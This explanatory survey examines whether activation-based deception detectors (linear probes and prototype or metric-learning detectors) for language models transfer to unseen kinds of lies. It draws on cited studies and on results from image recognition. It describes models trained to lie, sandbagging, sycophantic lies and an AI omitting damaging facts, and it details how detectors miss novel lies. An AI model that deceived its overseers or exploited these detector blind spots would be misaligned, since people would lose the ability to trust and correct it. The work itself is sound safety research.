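# Can similarity-based detectors on model activations catch kinds of deception absent from training?

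## What deception detectors read and what counts as an unseen type

A deception detector for a language model is a classifier that scores the model's activations, the numbers the model computes while writing an answer. The score should be higher when the answer is deceptive. Researchers want such detectors because a good lie can't be recognised from its text alone. Most published detectors are linear probes, which score activations along one learned direction. A similarity-based detector instead compares them with stored examples, or with the average of a group of examples (a prototype). It is often used after metric learning, a training step that moves examples with the same label closer together and examples with different labels further apart. Both kinds of detector learn from examples, and nobody has examples of every lie a model might tell. Whether either can recognise a new type of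 lie depends partly on what counts as a lie and what counts as a new type, which researchers define in several ways.

### Activations, layers and probes

In *Did you lie?*, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) trained a version of the open-weight model Qwen 3.6 27B to treat its user as a woman and to deny knowing the user's gender. When the user asks for a French translation of a sentence about going to the bakery, the model uses the feminine form, "allée". When the user asks directly whether the model believes they are male or female, the model writes in its reasoning that it knows the user is female and should deny it. It then lies, answering that it has no information about the user's gender.

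That denial is a string of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The model represents each token as a vector, a long list of numbers, which passes through a stack of layers that each add something to it. The vector for one token at one layer is called an activation. Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, a model that appears throughout this research, has 80 layers, and each of its activations contains 8,192 numbers. A ten-token answer therefore produces 800 activations.

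A detector usually needs a single vector, so researchers pick a layer and average its activations over the tokens of the answer. In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) chose layer 33 of Llama-3.3-70B after comparing results on their own data, while in *The Geometry of Lies*, Al Zami, Shanaz and colleagues (2026) use the middle layer as their main one. A linear probe then computes only one weighted sum of the vector's coordinates, so running it takes little compute.

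The probe's weights are learned from labelled examples. In *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026) use a common recipe in which they give the model a factual statement twice, once after an instruction to pretend to be an honest person and once after an instruction to pretend to be a deceptive one. They drop the last five tokens, so the text stops at, for example, "The blue whale is the...", before it is clear whether the sentence is true. They then train the probe to tell the two instructions apart. Nothing in this training resembles the denial about gender. The training text is also off-policy, meaning that somebody other than the model wrote it, whereas the denial is on-policy, meaning that the model wrote it.

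### What counts as a lie

A lie is an assertion that the model itself represents as false, whether or not it is actually false. *The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) compares the model's statement, its belief and the truth. The model lies if its statement differs from its belief and it intends the listener to accept the statement. It is merely inaccurate if its belief differs from the truth. A model with the wrong date for a battle is therefore honest when it gives that date, and a model that hallucinates a citation without representing it as invented is not lying either. One of the models that Cooney and colleagues trained does invent academic citations knowingly, and a reader who saw only the citations would have trouble telling the two cases apart.

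Deception includes more than lying, because true statements can mislead. In *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning*, Hollinsworth, Dombrowski and colleagues (2026) describe a curator asking a museum's AI system whether the collection is ready for a gala. The system has information that a prized Ming vase is probably counterfeit. It replies that preparations are going smoothly and talks about a new exhibit and a new desk, but doesn't mention the vase. A human annotator called this deceptive, but an automatic judge using an older prompt had labelled it truthful.

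To label a lie, a researcher has to establish what the model believes. Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026), in *Telling FIBS*, accept three kinds of evidence for what they call a knowing falsehood:

- The context contains it. A tool result states one thing and the model reports another, so anyone with the transcript can label the lie.
- The model says otherwise when the pressure is gone. The researcher removes the incentive to lie, changes as little else as possible, and asks again.
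- Training put the belief there. The model could not have done well on its training data without absorbing the fact.

Researchers most often check what a model believes by asking it the same question again. Ren and colleagues ask the question three times without pressure, add two indirect questions when the answer is yes or no, and record "no belief" if the answers conflict. Ying and colleagues use repeated questions to find sycophantic lies, in which a model tells users what they already think. They ask a science question plainly, then ask it again with a biography of an expert user who favours a particular answer. If the model switches to the user's answer, they count the switch as a lie.

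It is harder to verify that a model holds a belief instilled by training. Cooney and colleagues tested their Qwen 3.6 models on tasks where the user's gender matters only incidentally, and the models acted on the trained gender in 78% of cases. An earlier model that other researchers had trained to regard its user as female still assumed a male user 23% of the time. Cooney and colleagues also surveyed seven families of open-weight models trained to deceive and found limited evidence that most of them hold the beliefs they supposedly lie about. If a detector doesn't flag such a model, it may be correct, because the model may not be contradicting anything it believes.

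### Why the labels are disputed

Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) take this doubt much further in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*. They argue that researchers do not yet have the clearly labelled examples needed to test a detector for strategic deception, a systematic attempt to cause a false belief in someone else to bring about some outcome.

A reflex can look like strategic deception. A stick insect deceives birds without intending to, while a poker player bluffs to influence what an opponent concludes. A model trained to give wrong answers to anyone named Alice is probably closer to the insect. To find out, researchers would have to vary what the listener seems to believe and check whether the model's behaviour changes, but most datasets include no such test.

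Role-play is another obstacle. In one MASK scenario, the model plays a secret service agent, and the President asks it about a security breach. Gemini 2.5 Pro denied the breach but added stage directions about its posture and steady voice, as if it were writing fiction. When Smith and colleagues asked the same model who would be likely to write prompts like these, it very often guessed an AI safety researcher or a machine learning engineer. An actor who speaks false lines isn't deceiving anyone, so it is unclear whether a detector should flag a model that is playing a role.

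A prompt can also change what a model believes. Smith and colleagues told Gemini that it was Qwen, a different company's model, and then found it very hard to persuade Gemini otherwise. If the prompt did change Gemini's belief about itself, "I am Qwen" was an honest answer, but the usual procedure of asking again without the prompt would label it a lie.

The FIBS definition targets known falsehoods and drops intent, which makes examples easier to collect. Smith and colleagues think this is promising, but they point out that belief causes the same difficulties as intent. They also find labels taken from a model's written reasoning unsatisfactory, since those miss any deception the model does not write down. They accept that detectors trained on simple lies may generalise to strategic ones, but say that nobody can currently check this.

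Because of this dispute, careful researchers give the same transcript opposite labels. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) compare every statement with the beliefs of the default assistant, which they establish by sampling five answers without any persona. Under this rule, a model is lying when it plays a conspiracy theorist and calls the Moon landing a hoax. They chose the rule for safety reasons, since a user sees the same false content either way. Cooney and colleagues warn that a role-playing model may sincerely adopt the false belief, in which case it would not be lying by their definition. A poor score on role-played lies can therefore reflect a weak detector or a debatable label. This matters less when two detectors are tested on the same labels and only their ranking is of interest, but labels tied to role-play will still favour whichever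 detector responds to role-play.

### What "type" can mean

The simplest way to sort lies is by form. *Beyond Liars' Bench* (Moustafa, Feser and Mai, 2026) compares fabrications, omissions and exaggerations. Natarajan and colleagues use a more detailed list of sixteen kinds from the psychology of deception, including white lies, bluffs, evasion, concealment and partial truths.

Models also lie for different reasons. A model may lie because it was instructed to, to avoid helping someone do harm, to flatter the user, or to sandbag (underperform on purpose). Liars' Bench, a collection of on-policy lies and honest answers from four open-weight models, sorts its material by the reason for the lie and by what the lie is about. In one dataset, the model misstates whether it is a human or an AI. In another, it picks wrong answers to hazardous science questions, and in a third, it denies knowing the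 answers to such questions.

Deception can also vary by subject matter. Ying and colleagues separate statements that are true by definition from empirical, logical, fictional and ethical ones. Format can vary too, since a one-word reply and a long status report may contain the same lie.

A held-out type, which the researcher uses only for testing, can therefore be new in one respect and familiar in the others. In the preference-learning study by Hollinsworth and colleagues, the detectors had AUROCs (a measure of ranking, explained below) of 0.94 and 0.98 on a pool of lies that the models had mostly been instructed to tell. A minority came from the same scenarios with no added instruction to lie, and the detectors flagged only 9% of these on the smaller model and 2% on the larger one. The topic and format were familiar, and only the prompting had changed. The comparison is imperfect because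 the uninstructed lies were rare in the data rather than absent from it. They were also subtler, and several disclosed the damaging fact almost as plainly as the honest answer did.

A detector can also look better than it is when the wording of the lies is familiar. In the Liars' Bench dataset where models deny knowledge, 125 of the 139 lies by Llama-3.3-70B are worded as denials. Al Zami and colleagues found that checking whether a reply denies knowledge, without using activations, gives an AUROC of 0.916 on that dataset. A detector that had learned the wording of denials from other data would therefore seem to have recognised a new type of lie.

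### Three different tasks

In zero-shot transfer, the detector must tell lies from honest answers on a type of deception for which it has seen no labelled examples. Yoo and Skapars (2026), in *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, trained a probe only on role-played lies and tested it on three other datasets. It reached AUROCs of 0.874 and 0.706 on two sets of lies about insider trading, and 0.606 on sandbagging.

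Few-shot adaptation allows a handful of labelled examples of the new type. A similarity-based detector can simply add them to its support set, the labelled examples it keeps for comparison at test time. The border with zero-shot transfer is easy to cross without noticing. Yoo and Skapars also let labelled examples from the target dataset decide which components of the activations their probe could use, while its weights still came only from role-play. The two weaker scores rose by 0.22 and 0.23. They present this, correctly, as an upper bound. Choosing a layer or the best of many probes after looking at the test results lets in the same kind of help. (Al Zami and colleagues use "zero-shot" more strictly, for directions built without any labelled lies at all.)

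Novelty detection is less demanding because the detector only has to flag answers unlike anything in its reference data, not identify lies. It could flag an honest reply in an unfamiliar format just as easily as a lie. That may be good enough for sending unusual answers to a human reviewer, but a high score on this task is no evidence that the detector transfers to unseen kinds of deception.

### How researchers score a detector

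Leave-one-type-out testing is the natural way to test zero-shot transfer. With six types of lie, the researcher trains on five, tests on the sixth, and repeats this with each type held out in turn. Many studies use a harder test, training on one type and testing on all the others. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026) explains that holding types out is meant to show whether a probe detects lying in general or only the type of lie in its training data.

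The usual score is the AUROC, short for "area under the receiver operating characteristic curve". It equals the chance that a randomly chosen lie gets a higher score $s$ than a randomly chosen honest answer:

$$\text{AUROC} = P\big(s(\text{lie}) > s(\text{honest})\big)$$

A perfect detector scores 1 and guessing scores 0.5. A detector that scores below 0.5 tends to rank honest answers above lies. Moustafa and colleagues found that a standard linear probe on the model Mistral-Small scored about 0.14 on lies that deny knowledge. The activations did contain usable information. Reversing the probe's sign would give about 0.86, and a probe trained on part of the same dataset, reading the activations after a follow-up question, reached about 0.94. But knowing that the sign needs reversing requires labelled examples of the new type.

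AUROC measures only how well a detector ranks lies above honest answers. A working detector also needs a cutoff above which it raises an alarm, so researchers report recall at a fixed false-positive rate, which is the share of lies the detector catches when the cutoff is set to flag, say, 1% of honest answers. A detector can have a high AUROC and still have low recall at that rate. If a test set has 100 lies and 10,000 honest answers, and a detector scores every lie above 9,500 of the honest answers and below the other 500, its AUROC is 0.95, but it catches no lies at a 1% false-positive rate. Any cutoff low enough to catch a lie also flags those 500 honest answers, so even when the detector catches all 100 lies, five out of six alarms are false.

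Real detectors show milder versions of this. One detector in the preference-learning study by Hollinsworth and colleagues had an AUROC of 0.996 but still flagged 10.3% of honest answers when its cutoff was set low enough to catch every lie.

A detector's accuracy also depends on how its cutoff is set. Researchers often set it on answers to harmless instructions, and a new type of lie can shift all the scores relative to that cutoff. On the models that Cooney and colleagues trained to lie, an instruction-pair probe had a median balanced accuracy of only 0.52 despite an AUROC of 0.75. (Balanced accuracy averages the share of lies caught and the share of honest answers passed, so 0.5 is guessing.) Cooney and colleagues also re-ran a 2025 experiment in which Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues reported catching at least 96% of lies at a 1% false-positive rate. The released code had set the cutoff from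 individual tokens instead of whole answers, and correcting this lowered the figure to 73.2%. Al Zami and colleagues avoided such shifts by setting a separate cutoff for each dataset, using its own honest answers. At a false-positive rate of 1%, none of the six detectors they tested this way caught half of the lies on any model.

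## How similarity scores and linear probes are computed, and when they agree

In their simplest forms, linear probes and similarity-based detectors compute the same score. A detector that compares an activation with the average activations for lies and for honest answers is a linear probe, so it can miss a new type of lie, just as other linear probes can.

In the formulas below, $x$ is an activation, $\mu_H$ and $\mu_L$ are the average activations of the honest answers and the lies in the training data, and $s(x)$ is the detector's score. Adding a constant to every score, or multiplying every score by the same positive number, doesn't change the ranking, so AUROC stays the same.

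### Three ways to fit a linear probe

A linear probe's score is $s(x) = w^\top x + b$, where the weights $w$ give the probe's direction and $b$ is a constant. Researchers choose $w$ in several ways.

Logistic regression turns the score into a probability that the answer is a lie, $p(x) = 1/(1+e^{-s(x)})$, and looks for the $w$ and $b$ that minimise

$$-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\Big[y_i\log p(x_i) + (1-y_i)\log\big(1-p(x_i)\big)\Big] + \lambda\|w\|^2$$

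where $y_i$ is 1 for a lie and 0 for an honest answer. The last term penalises large weights. Some penalty is usually necessary, because a few hundred examples in a space of 8,192 dimensions can usually be separated perfectly along many different directions.

The difference of means needs no optimisation at all:

$$w = \mu_L - \mu_H$$

Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, tested the difference-of-means probe on true and false statements fed to LLaMA-2 models. They argue that if a model represents truth along one direction and an unrelated feature along another, and the two are not quite at right angles, logistic regression tilts its direction away from truth to avoid interference from the unrelated feature. The difference of means stays on the truth direction as long as the other feature varies independently of truth. They also pushed the activations of false statements along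 each probe's direction to make the model treat them as true. On LLaMA-2-13B, with directions fitted to statements about cities, the difference of means closed 77% of the gap between false and true statements, and logistic regression closed 13%. The two probes classified statements about equally well on the larger models.

Linear discriminant analysis corrects the difference of means for how much the data vary:

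$$w = \Sigma^{-1}(\mu_L - \mu_H)$$

Here $\Sigma$ is the within-class covariance matrix, which records how activations vary around the average of their own class. Multiplying by its inverse reduces the weight on directions in which activations vary a lot within a class. Marks and Tegmark prove that logistic regression finds the same direction if lies and honest answers follow Gaussian distributions with the same covariance and data are unlimited. They apply the correction only when testing on the dataset that supplied the training examples. For other datasets they use the plain difference of means, since the covariance may not fit.

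### Scores based on distance

A nearest-prototype detector stores one average per class, $c_H$ and $c_L$, and compares the squared distances to them:

$$s(x) = \|x - c_H\|^2 - \|x - c_L\|^2$$

The score is positive when the activation is closer to the average lie. A nearest-neighbour detector instead uses the closest example of each class in its support set:

$$s(x) = \min_{i \in H}\|x - x_i\|^2 - \min_{j \in L}\|x - x_j\|^2$$

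A common variant finds the $k$ closest examples and takes the share of them that are lies.

Both formulas treat all directions alike. Mahalanobis distance rescales them by the covariance:

$$d(x,\mu)^2 = (x-\mu)^\top\Sigma^{-1}(x-\mu)$$

With a single coordinate, $d$ is the number of standard deviations between $x$ and the mean. *How is BERT surprised?* (Li, Zhu and colleagues, 2021) points out that under a Gaussian distribution, a large Mahalanobis distance corresponds exactly to a low likelihood. A novelty detector can therefore use $d(x,\mu_H)^2$, the squared distance from honest answers, as its score, and it needs no examples of lies.

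The inverse covariance is only one way to weight directions. Metric learning can instead choose the matrix from labelled examples:

$$d_M(x,x')^2 = (x-x')^\top M\,(x-x'), \qquad M = L^\top L$$

*Distance Metric Learning for Large Margin Nearest Neighbor Classification* (Weinberger and Saul, 2009) shows that this equals $\|Lx - Lx'\|^2$, the ordinary squared distance after mapping both points through $L$. If $L$ halves a coordinate, differences along it contribute a quarter as much to the squared distance. $L$ can also have fewer rows than the activation has coordinates, in which case it projects the data into a smaller space (*A Survey on Metric Learning for Feature Vectors and Structured Data*, 2013). Distances are then faster to compute, but two activations that differ only in a discarded direction become identical.

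### Training an embedding

An embedding $f$ can be a linear map like $L$ or a neural network. Researchers often train it with the triplet loss, which Schroff, Kalenichenko and Philbin (2015), in *FaceNet*, used for face recognition. Each training step uses an anchor $a$, a positive $p$ with the same label, and a negative $n$ with a different label:

$$\max\big(0,\ \|f(a)-f(p)\|^2 - \|f(a)-f(n)\|^2 + \alpha\big)$$

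The margin $\alpha$, which was 0.2 in FaceNet, sets how much farther the negative must be from the anchor than the positive is, in squared distance. If the squared distances are 0.5 to the positive and 0.6 to the negative, the loss is 0.1. Once the squared distance to the negative reaches 0.7, the loss is zero and the triplet has no effect on training. In a deception detector, the anchor and positive might be two lies and the negative an honest answer.

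Training with a triplet loss produces an embedding but doesn't classify inputs, so the detector still needs a decision rule. For example, *Semi-Supervised Learning using Siamese Networks* (Sahito, Frank and Pfahringer, 2021) trains on triplets and then labels new images by their nearest neighbours in the embedding.

Prototypical networks build the decision rule into training. Snell, Swersky and Zemel (2017), in *Prototypical Networks for Few-shot Learning*, train in episodes. For each episode they draw some classes at random, average the embeddings of a few support examples $S_k$ from each class, and classify other examples by their distance to those averages:

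$$c_k = \frac{1}{|S_k|}\sum_{i\in S_k} f(x_i), \qquad p(y=k\mid x) = \frac{\exp\big(-\|f(x)-c_k\|^2\big)}{\sum_{k'}\exp\big(-\|f(x)-c_{k'}\|^2\big)}$$

The loss is $-\log p(y=k\mid x)$ for the correct class $k$. The classes change from one episode to the next, so training favours an embedding in which a new class's average can be used immediately.

### Why two prototypes give a linear probe

Write $z$ for the embedding of $x$ and expand the two squared distances:

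$$\|z-c_H\|^2 = z^\top z - 2c_H^\top z + c_H^\top c_H$$
$$\|z-c_L\|^2 = z^\top z - 2c_L^\top z + c_L^\top c_L$$

The only term that is quadratic in $z$ is $z^\top z$. It appears in both lines, so subtracting one from the other removes it:

$$s = 2(c_L - c_H)^\top z + \|c_H\|^2 - \|c_L\|^2$$

What remains is a weighted sum of the coordinates plus a constant. Snell and colleagues make this point for prototypical networks, and Mensink, Verbeek and colleagues (2012), in *Metric Learning for Large Scale Image Classification*, had made it for class averages under a learned linear metric. When the embedding is linear, $z = Lx$ and each prototype is the embedded class average, so the score on the original activations has the direction

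$$w = 2M(\mu_L - \mu_H)$$

The direction is the difference of means if $M$ is the identity matrix, and that of linear discriminant analysis if $M = \Sigma^{-1}$. Mensink and colleagues add that $M = (\Sigma + \lambda I)^{-1}$ gives ridge regression, a penalised form of least squares, when the classes are the same size. This helps with activations because a covariance matrix over 8,192 coordinates has more than 33 million distinct entries, and it has no inverse when there are fewer examples than coordinates. Adding $\lambda I$ makes it invertible. As $\lambda$ grows, the direction moves from linear discriminant analysis towards the difference of means.

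Conversely, for any linear probe $w$ that scores the average lie above the average honest answer, there is a nearest-prototype detector that ranks every answer exactly as the probe does. Using $w^\top$ as a one-row map $L$ gives the detector's metric, $M = ww^\top$, and $M(\mu_L-\mu_H)$ is then $w$ times a positive number.

A metric detector with one prototype per class and a linear embedding is therefore a linear probe fitted differently. With two classes, the prototypical-network loss is the logistic-regression loss applied to this score, except that the weights must have the form $2M(\mu_L-\mu_H)$ and the class averages come from small random samples. The triplet loss may produce a different direction. If a metric detector of this kind beats logistic regression on a type of deception held out of training, its training has produced a better direction, because both decision rules are linear.

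A linear classifier can also come to agree with a nearest-average rule in networks that learn their own features. In *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training*, Papyan, Han and Donoho (2020) trained three designs of image classifier on seven datasets, continuing well after the networks had stopped making errors on the training images. The features of each class clustered around their average, and the final linear layer came to pick the class with the nearest average. So for classes in the training data, replacing a linear layer on a thoroughly trained embedding with prototypes may change very little.

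### What breaks the equivalence

The derivation needs exactly two squared distances with the same quadratic term. Several common design choices remove that condition:

- Several prototypes per class. The detector uses the nearest prototype of each class, so its boundary consists of straight pieces joined at angles. Someone also has to decide how to divide each class into groups.
- Nearest neighbours. Every stored example acts as its own prototype, and the boundary can bend around each one. With a single example per class, the method is the same as nearest prototype.
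- A non-linear embedding. The boundary is flat in the embedding but can be curved in the original activations. Even a linear map becomes non-linear if the detector then rescales each embedding to length 1, as FaceNet does.
- Unequal covariances. If honest answers and lies each have their own covariance matrix, the term $x^\top(\Sigma_H^{-1}-\Sigma_L^{-1})x$ survives the subtraction, and the score is quadratic.
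- A threshold on distance. A detector that flags anything too far from honest answers uses only one distance, so nothing cancels its quadratic term.

The last case can use the same fitted quantities as a linear classifier. In *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018) compute an average for each class and one shared covariance matrix. Choosing the class with the smallest Mahalanobis distance is a linear rule, but flagging unfamiliar images by the size of that distance is not. To add a new class, they compute its average and update the shared covariance, without retraining the network.

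### A new type that reverses the ranking

Extra flexibility doesn't guarantee transfer. Suppose activations have two coordinates, $x_1$, which tracks deception, and $x_2$, which tracks how guarded the wording is. In the training data, all the lies are guarded and all the honest answers are relaxed. In the new type of deception, the model lies by flattering users in a relaxed tone, and its honest answers are guarded.

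| Group | $x_1$ | $x_2$ |
|---|---|---|
| Training, honest | 0 | 0 |
| Training, lies | 1 | 3 |
| New type, honest | 0 | 3 |
| New type, lies | 1 | 0 |

The nearest-prototype score is

$$x_1^2 + x_2^2 - (x_1-1)^2 - (x_2-3)^2 = 2x_1 + 6x_2 - 10$$

It gives the new honest answers +8 and the new lies −8, so the prototype detector and the difference-of-means probe both rank every new honest answer as more deceptive than every new lie. Nearest neighbours also fail, because the new honest answers are 1 away from the training lies and 3 away from the training honest answers. Distance from the honest centre fails too, because the new honest answers are 3 away from it and the new lies are 1 away.

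Adding one labelled lie and one labelled honest answer of the new type fixes nearest-neighbour matching, because other answers of that type land next to them. The difference of means needs more examples to rank the new type correctly. If the original training data has 100 lies and 100 honest answers, it needs more than 80 new ones of each. If the two types get equal weight, the honest average moves to (0, 1.5) and the lie average to (1, 1.5). The difference is then (1, 0), which ignores wording and works on both types.

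Logistic regression, like nearest neighbours, can use a single pair of new examples. When a straight line can separate the classes, logistic regression without a penalty converges to the line that leaves the widest gap between them, as Marks and Tegmark note. For these four centres, that line is $x_1 = 0.5$, however many copies of the old examples there are. In real activations, with a penalty and noisy clusters, one pair would have less influence.

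The covariance can also prevent the inversion without any labels from the new type. If answers in each training class have standard deviations $\sigma_1$ and $\sigma_2$ along the two coordinates, linear discriminant analysis uses the weights $1/\sigma_1^2$ and $3/\sigma_2^2$. It ranks the new type correctly whenever $\sigma_2$ is more than three times $\sigma_1$. So if guardedness varies enough among lies and among honest answers in the training data, the probe gives it too little weight to cause the inversion. A prototype detector that uses the same Mahalanobis distance also avoids the inversion in this case.

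Marks and Tegmark found this pattern in a real model, though with false statements instead of lies. In LLaMA-2-13B, the direction from false to true statements of the form "x is larger than y" was opposite to the direction for "x is smaller than y". In the larger 70B model, the two directions lined up. They suggest that a model can represent a feature that correlates with truth in one dataset and with falsehood in another. For example, the close association between "Paris" and "France" goes with truth in "Paris is in France" but with falsehood in "Paris is not in France". Probes they trained to tell likely text from unlikely text did worse than chance at telling true from false on some datasets where true statements tend to be improbable. Training on statements together with their opposites, the same remedy as pooling the two types above, improved transfer, including to datasets with a very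 different structure.

### Lies on the far side of honest answers

Distance from honest answers does better when new lies lie on the opposite side of honest answers from the training lies. Suppose there is only one coordinate, with honest answers at 0, training lies at +3 and new lies at −3, and all the clusters are equally tight. A linear probe gives larger values higher deception scores, so it ranks the new lies below the honest answers. The nearest-prototype score is $6x - 9$, which is −9 for honest answers and −27 for the new lies. Nearest neighbours also match the new lies to honest answers, which are 3 away, while the training lies are 6 away. Only distance from the honest centre catches the new lies, because it is 3 for them and 0 for honest answers.

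It would give exactly the same score to a harmless answer at −3. Li and colleagues saw this kind of false alarm when they fitted Gaussians to the activations of three language models on ordinary English. In the lower layers, words landed far from the centre simply because they were rare. They also saw the opposite error, in which grammatical but implausible sentences, such as one where a customer serves a waitress, did not stand out at any intermediate layer. A lie that leaves the activations close to normal would be missed in the same way.

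### Labels for honesty or labels for type

Metric learning might seem to offer a way round these problems by learning which directions matter, but what it learns depends on the labels. With only two labels, honest and deceptive, a bluff and a fabrication can serve as anchor and positive but never as anchor and negative. The triplet loss therefore never rewards keeping them apart, and it often rewards moving them together. For a linear embedding, Mensink and colleagues give the gradient of an active triplet as

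$$2L\big[(a-p)(a-p)^\top - (a-n)(a-n)^\top\big]$$

Training moves $L$ against this gradient, which shrinks distances along the direction in which the two lies differ and stretches distances along the direction in which the lie differs from the honest answer.

This sometimes helps the detector. If the training data include both types of lie from the guardedness example, one triplet has its anchor at (0,0), its positive at (0,3) and its negative at (1,0). With a margin of 0.2, its loss is 9 − 1 + 0.2 = 8.2, and the embedding can reduce it by shrinking $x_2$, the misleading coordinate. A third type of lie that differed from the others only in its wording would then be easy to recognise.

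But the discarded direction can also be the one needed to detect a new type of lie. Suppose honest answers centre on (0,0), bluffs on (3,2) and fabrications on (3,−2), and a new type of lie appears at (0,2). An embedding that keeps only $x_1$ still separates the training data perfectly, but it maps the new lies to the same point as the honest answers, so no later threshold or labelled example can separate them.

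How much the embedding shrinks $x_2$ depends on the quality of the labels. Schroff and colleagues preferred the triplet loss partly because it lets the photos of one person stay spread out, as long as photos of other people are further away. With clean labels, deceptive answers can stay spread out in the same way. The triplet with a bluff as anchor, a fabrication as positive and an honest answer as negative has a loss of 16 − 13 + 0.2 = 3.2, and the loss reaches zero once the embedding has shrunk $x_2$ by about 14%. *Rethinking preventing class-collapsing in metric learning with margin-based losses* (Levi, Xiao and colleagues, 2020) proves that when labels contain random errors, the embedding with the lowest expected triplet loss maps each class to a single point. Roughly speaking, mislabelled examples keep producing triplets that no arrangement can satisfy, so training keeps pulling each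 class together. Deception labels are noisy too, although errors caused by role-play or mistaken beliefs are more systematic than the random errors in the proof.

In the same study, Levi and colleagues trained an embedding on handwritten digits labelled only as odd or even, then checked how often an image's nearest neighbour was the same digit. For digits in the training data, the rate rose from 42.0% to 65.8% when each anchor was paired only with its closest same-label example, which removes most of the pull between different digits. For digits absent from training, it rose from 35.2% to 42.3%. On a dataset of handwritten characters labelled only by alphabet, this pairing made the embedding slightly worse at matching alphabets in the training data (94.5% against 99.9%) but better at matching individual letters (77.5% against 70.3%). An earlier method by Weinberger and Saul similarly doesn't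 try to bring the whole class together, because a nearest-neighbour classifier needs only an example's closest neighbours to share its label.

Labelling each lie by type forces the embedding to keep $x_2$, because a fabrication can now be the negative for a pair of bluffs. The new lies at (0,2) therefore remain distinguishable from ordinary honest answers. If the detector's score is the squared distance to the honest prototype minus the squared distance to the nearest lie prototype, the new lies score 4 − 9 = −5 and ordinary honest answers score 0 − 13 = −13. This correctly ranks the new lies above the honest answers, but a cutoff at zero would miss them, and a harmless new kind of answer at (0,2) would also score −5.

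However, labeling lies by type means that training no longer pulls different types together, which removes the pressure to find a feature they share. FaceNet doesn't need such a feature because it only has to decide whether two photos show the same person, a question that also applies to people absent from training. Knowing that the answers in a new cluster resemble one another doesn't reveal whether they are lies. Type labels therefore suit novelty detection and few-shot adaptation, where a person can inspect or label some of the new cluster. Zero-shot transfer needs a feature that old and new lies share. Labels for honesty alone reward finding one, if it exists and the training data are varied enough to separate it from features like guarded wording.

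## What image recognition found about classes absent from training

For more than a decade, computer vision researchers have trained classifiers on some classes of image and tested them on others, with mixed results for similarity-based methods. An embedding trained on some bird species helps match photos of other species. But ordinary classifiers trained with equal care usually do about as well as methods designed around distance, and in several tests they did better when the new images looked very different from the training images. Most of this evidence dates from 2017 to 2021, and later results mostly agree with it.

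### Rejecting a new class and learning one

In open-set recognition, a classifier must reject images that belong to none of the classes it was trained on. A classifier trained on six handwritten digits should label those six correctly and flag the other four as unknown, instead of assigning them to the closest known class. *Open-Set Recognition* (Vaze, Han and colleagues, 2021) defines the output as a probability for each known class plus a score for whether the image belongs to any of them, so the task combines novelty detection with classification.

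In the standard tests, researchers train a model on some classes of an existing dataset and treat the rest as unknown. For digits, house numbers and the object dataset CIFAR-10, they use six known classes and four unknown ones. A harder test uses 20 known and 180 unknown classes from TinyImageNet, a collection of small photographs. Researchers repeat each test with five different splits of the classes and report the AUROC for separating known classes from unknown ones.

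Image recognition researchers have traditionally described a test's difficulty by its "openness", which depends only on the numbers of known and unknown classes. Vaze and colleagues found that which unknown classes are chosen matters much more than how many there are. Performance fell by only about 0.6 percentage points when they used 10,000 unknown classes instead of 1,000, but by 5 to 6 points when they kept the number the same and chose classes more similar to the known ones.

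Few-shot learning means recognising new classes from a handful of examples. The classifier gets a support set with one or five labelled images of each new class, then sorts further images among those classes. There are usually five new classes, so random guessing is right 20% of the time. The most common dataset, miniImageNet, has 64 classes for training, 16 for tuning and 20 for testing.

Prototypical networks did well on these tests when Snell and colleagues introduced them. Given one example each of five unseen handwritten characters, they were 98.8% accurate. On miniImageNet they were 49.4% accurate with one example per class and 68.2% with five, while nearest-neighbour matching on the features of an ordinary classifier was 28.9% and 49.8% accurate. Later work showed that much of this gap came from a weak baseline, so the results were weaker evidence for training a network to compare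 examples than they first seemed.

### Better classifiers also reject more unknown images

By 2021, researchers had proposed many specialised methods for open-set recognition. Most papers reported easily beating an ordinary classifier that treats an image as unknown if its highest class probability is low. One might expect a classifier that fits its known classes very well to be worse at detecting unknown ones, because its features would be too specific to the classes it knows.

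Vaze and colleagues found instead that models more accurate on known classes were also better at detecting unknown ones. They trained an ordinary classifier and two versions of a leading distance-based method, ARPL, which learns a point for each class that represents everything outside the class. Across the standard datasets, accuracy on known classes had a correlation of 0.95 with AUROC on unknown ones. Some of that correlation probably arises because both tasks are easier on digits than on photographs. But when they compared different networks on a single dataset, ImageNet, the correlation was still 0.88 for unknown classes similar to the known ones and 0.63 for less similar ones. Within one family of networks, ResNets, it was at least 0.99 in both cases.

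They then improved the ordinary classifier with longer training, more varied distortions of the training images, and label smoothing, which makes the target probabilities less extreme. They also replaced the highest probability with the highest logit, the raw class score before conversion to probabilities. Images from unknown classes tend to produce smaller feature vectors, and the conversion removes much of the information about vector size. On TinyImageNet, the AUROC rose from the previously reported 0.577 to 0.830. With the same training improvements, ARPL scored 0.825, and the two methods' averages over six benchmarks differed by 0.0003.

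The two methods' scores differed more on harder tests, but neither method scored higher on all of them. With unknown bird species similar to the known ones, the ordinary classifier scored 0.793 and ARPL 0.755. On ImageNet, again with unknown classes similar to the known ones, ARPL scored slightly higher, at 0.740 against 0.728. Much of the apparent progress in specialised methods could therefore have come from better training of the underlying classifier.

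Miller, Sünderhauf and colleagues (2024), in *Open-Set Recognition in the Age of Vision-Language Models*, repeated the comparison with models such as CLIP, which classify an image by comparing its embedding with those of class names. These models were trained on images of almost everything, so an unknown class here means one whose name is missing from the list. Miller and colleagues classified each of 50,000 ImageNet images twice, first with all 1,000 names and then with the correct name removed, which made every answer wrong. They measured how well a model's confidence separated its correct answers in the first round from its errors in the second.

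The more accurate of the six classifiers generally separated them better. The main measure, the area under a precision-recall curve, automatically favours accurate models because more of their answers are correct. But the AUROCs showed nearly the same pattern. CLIP, with 62.1% accuracy, scored 0.797, and LanguageBind, with 78.5%, scored 0.839.

Object detectors, which also have to locate each object in the image, showed no clear relation between accuracy on known classes and open-set performance. ViLD was the most accurate of the seven detectors on known classes but had the worst open-set performance. The pattern from 2021 has held up for image classifiers, but it isn't a general rule about recognition systems.

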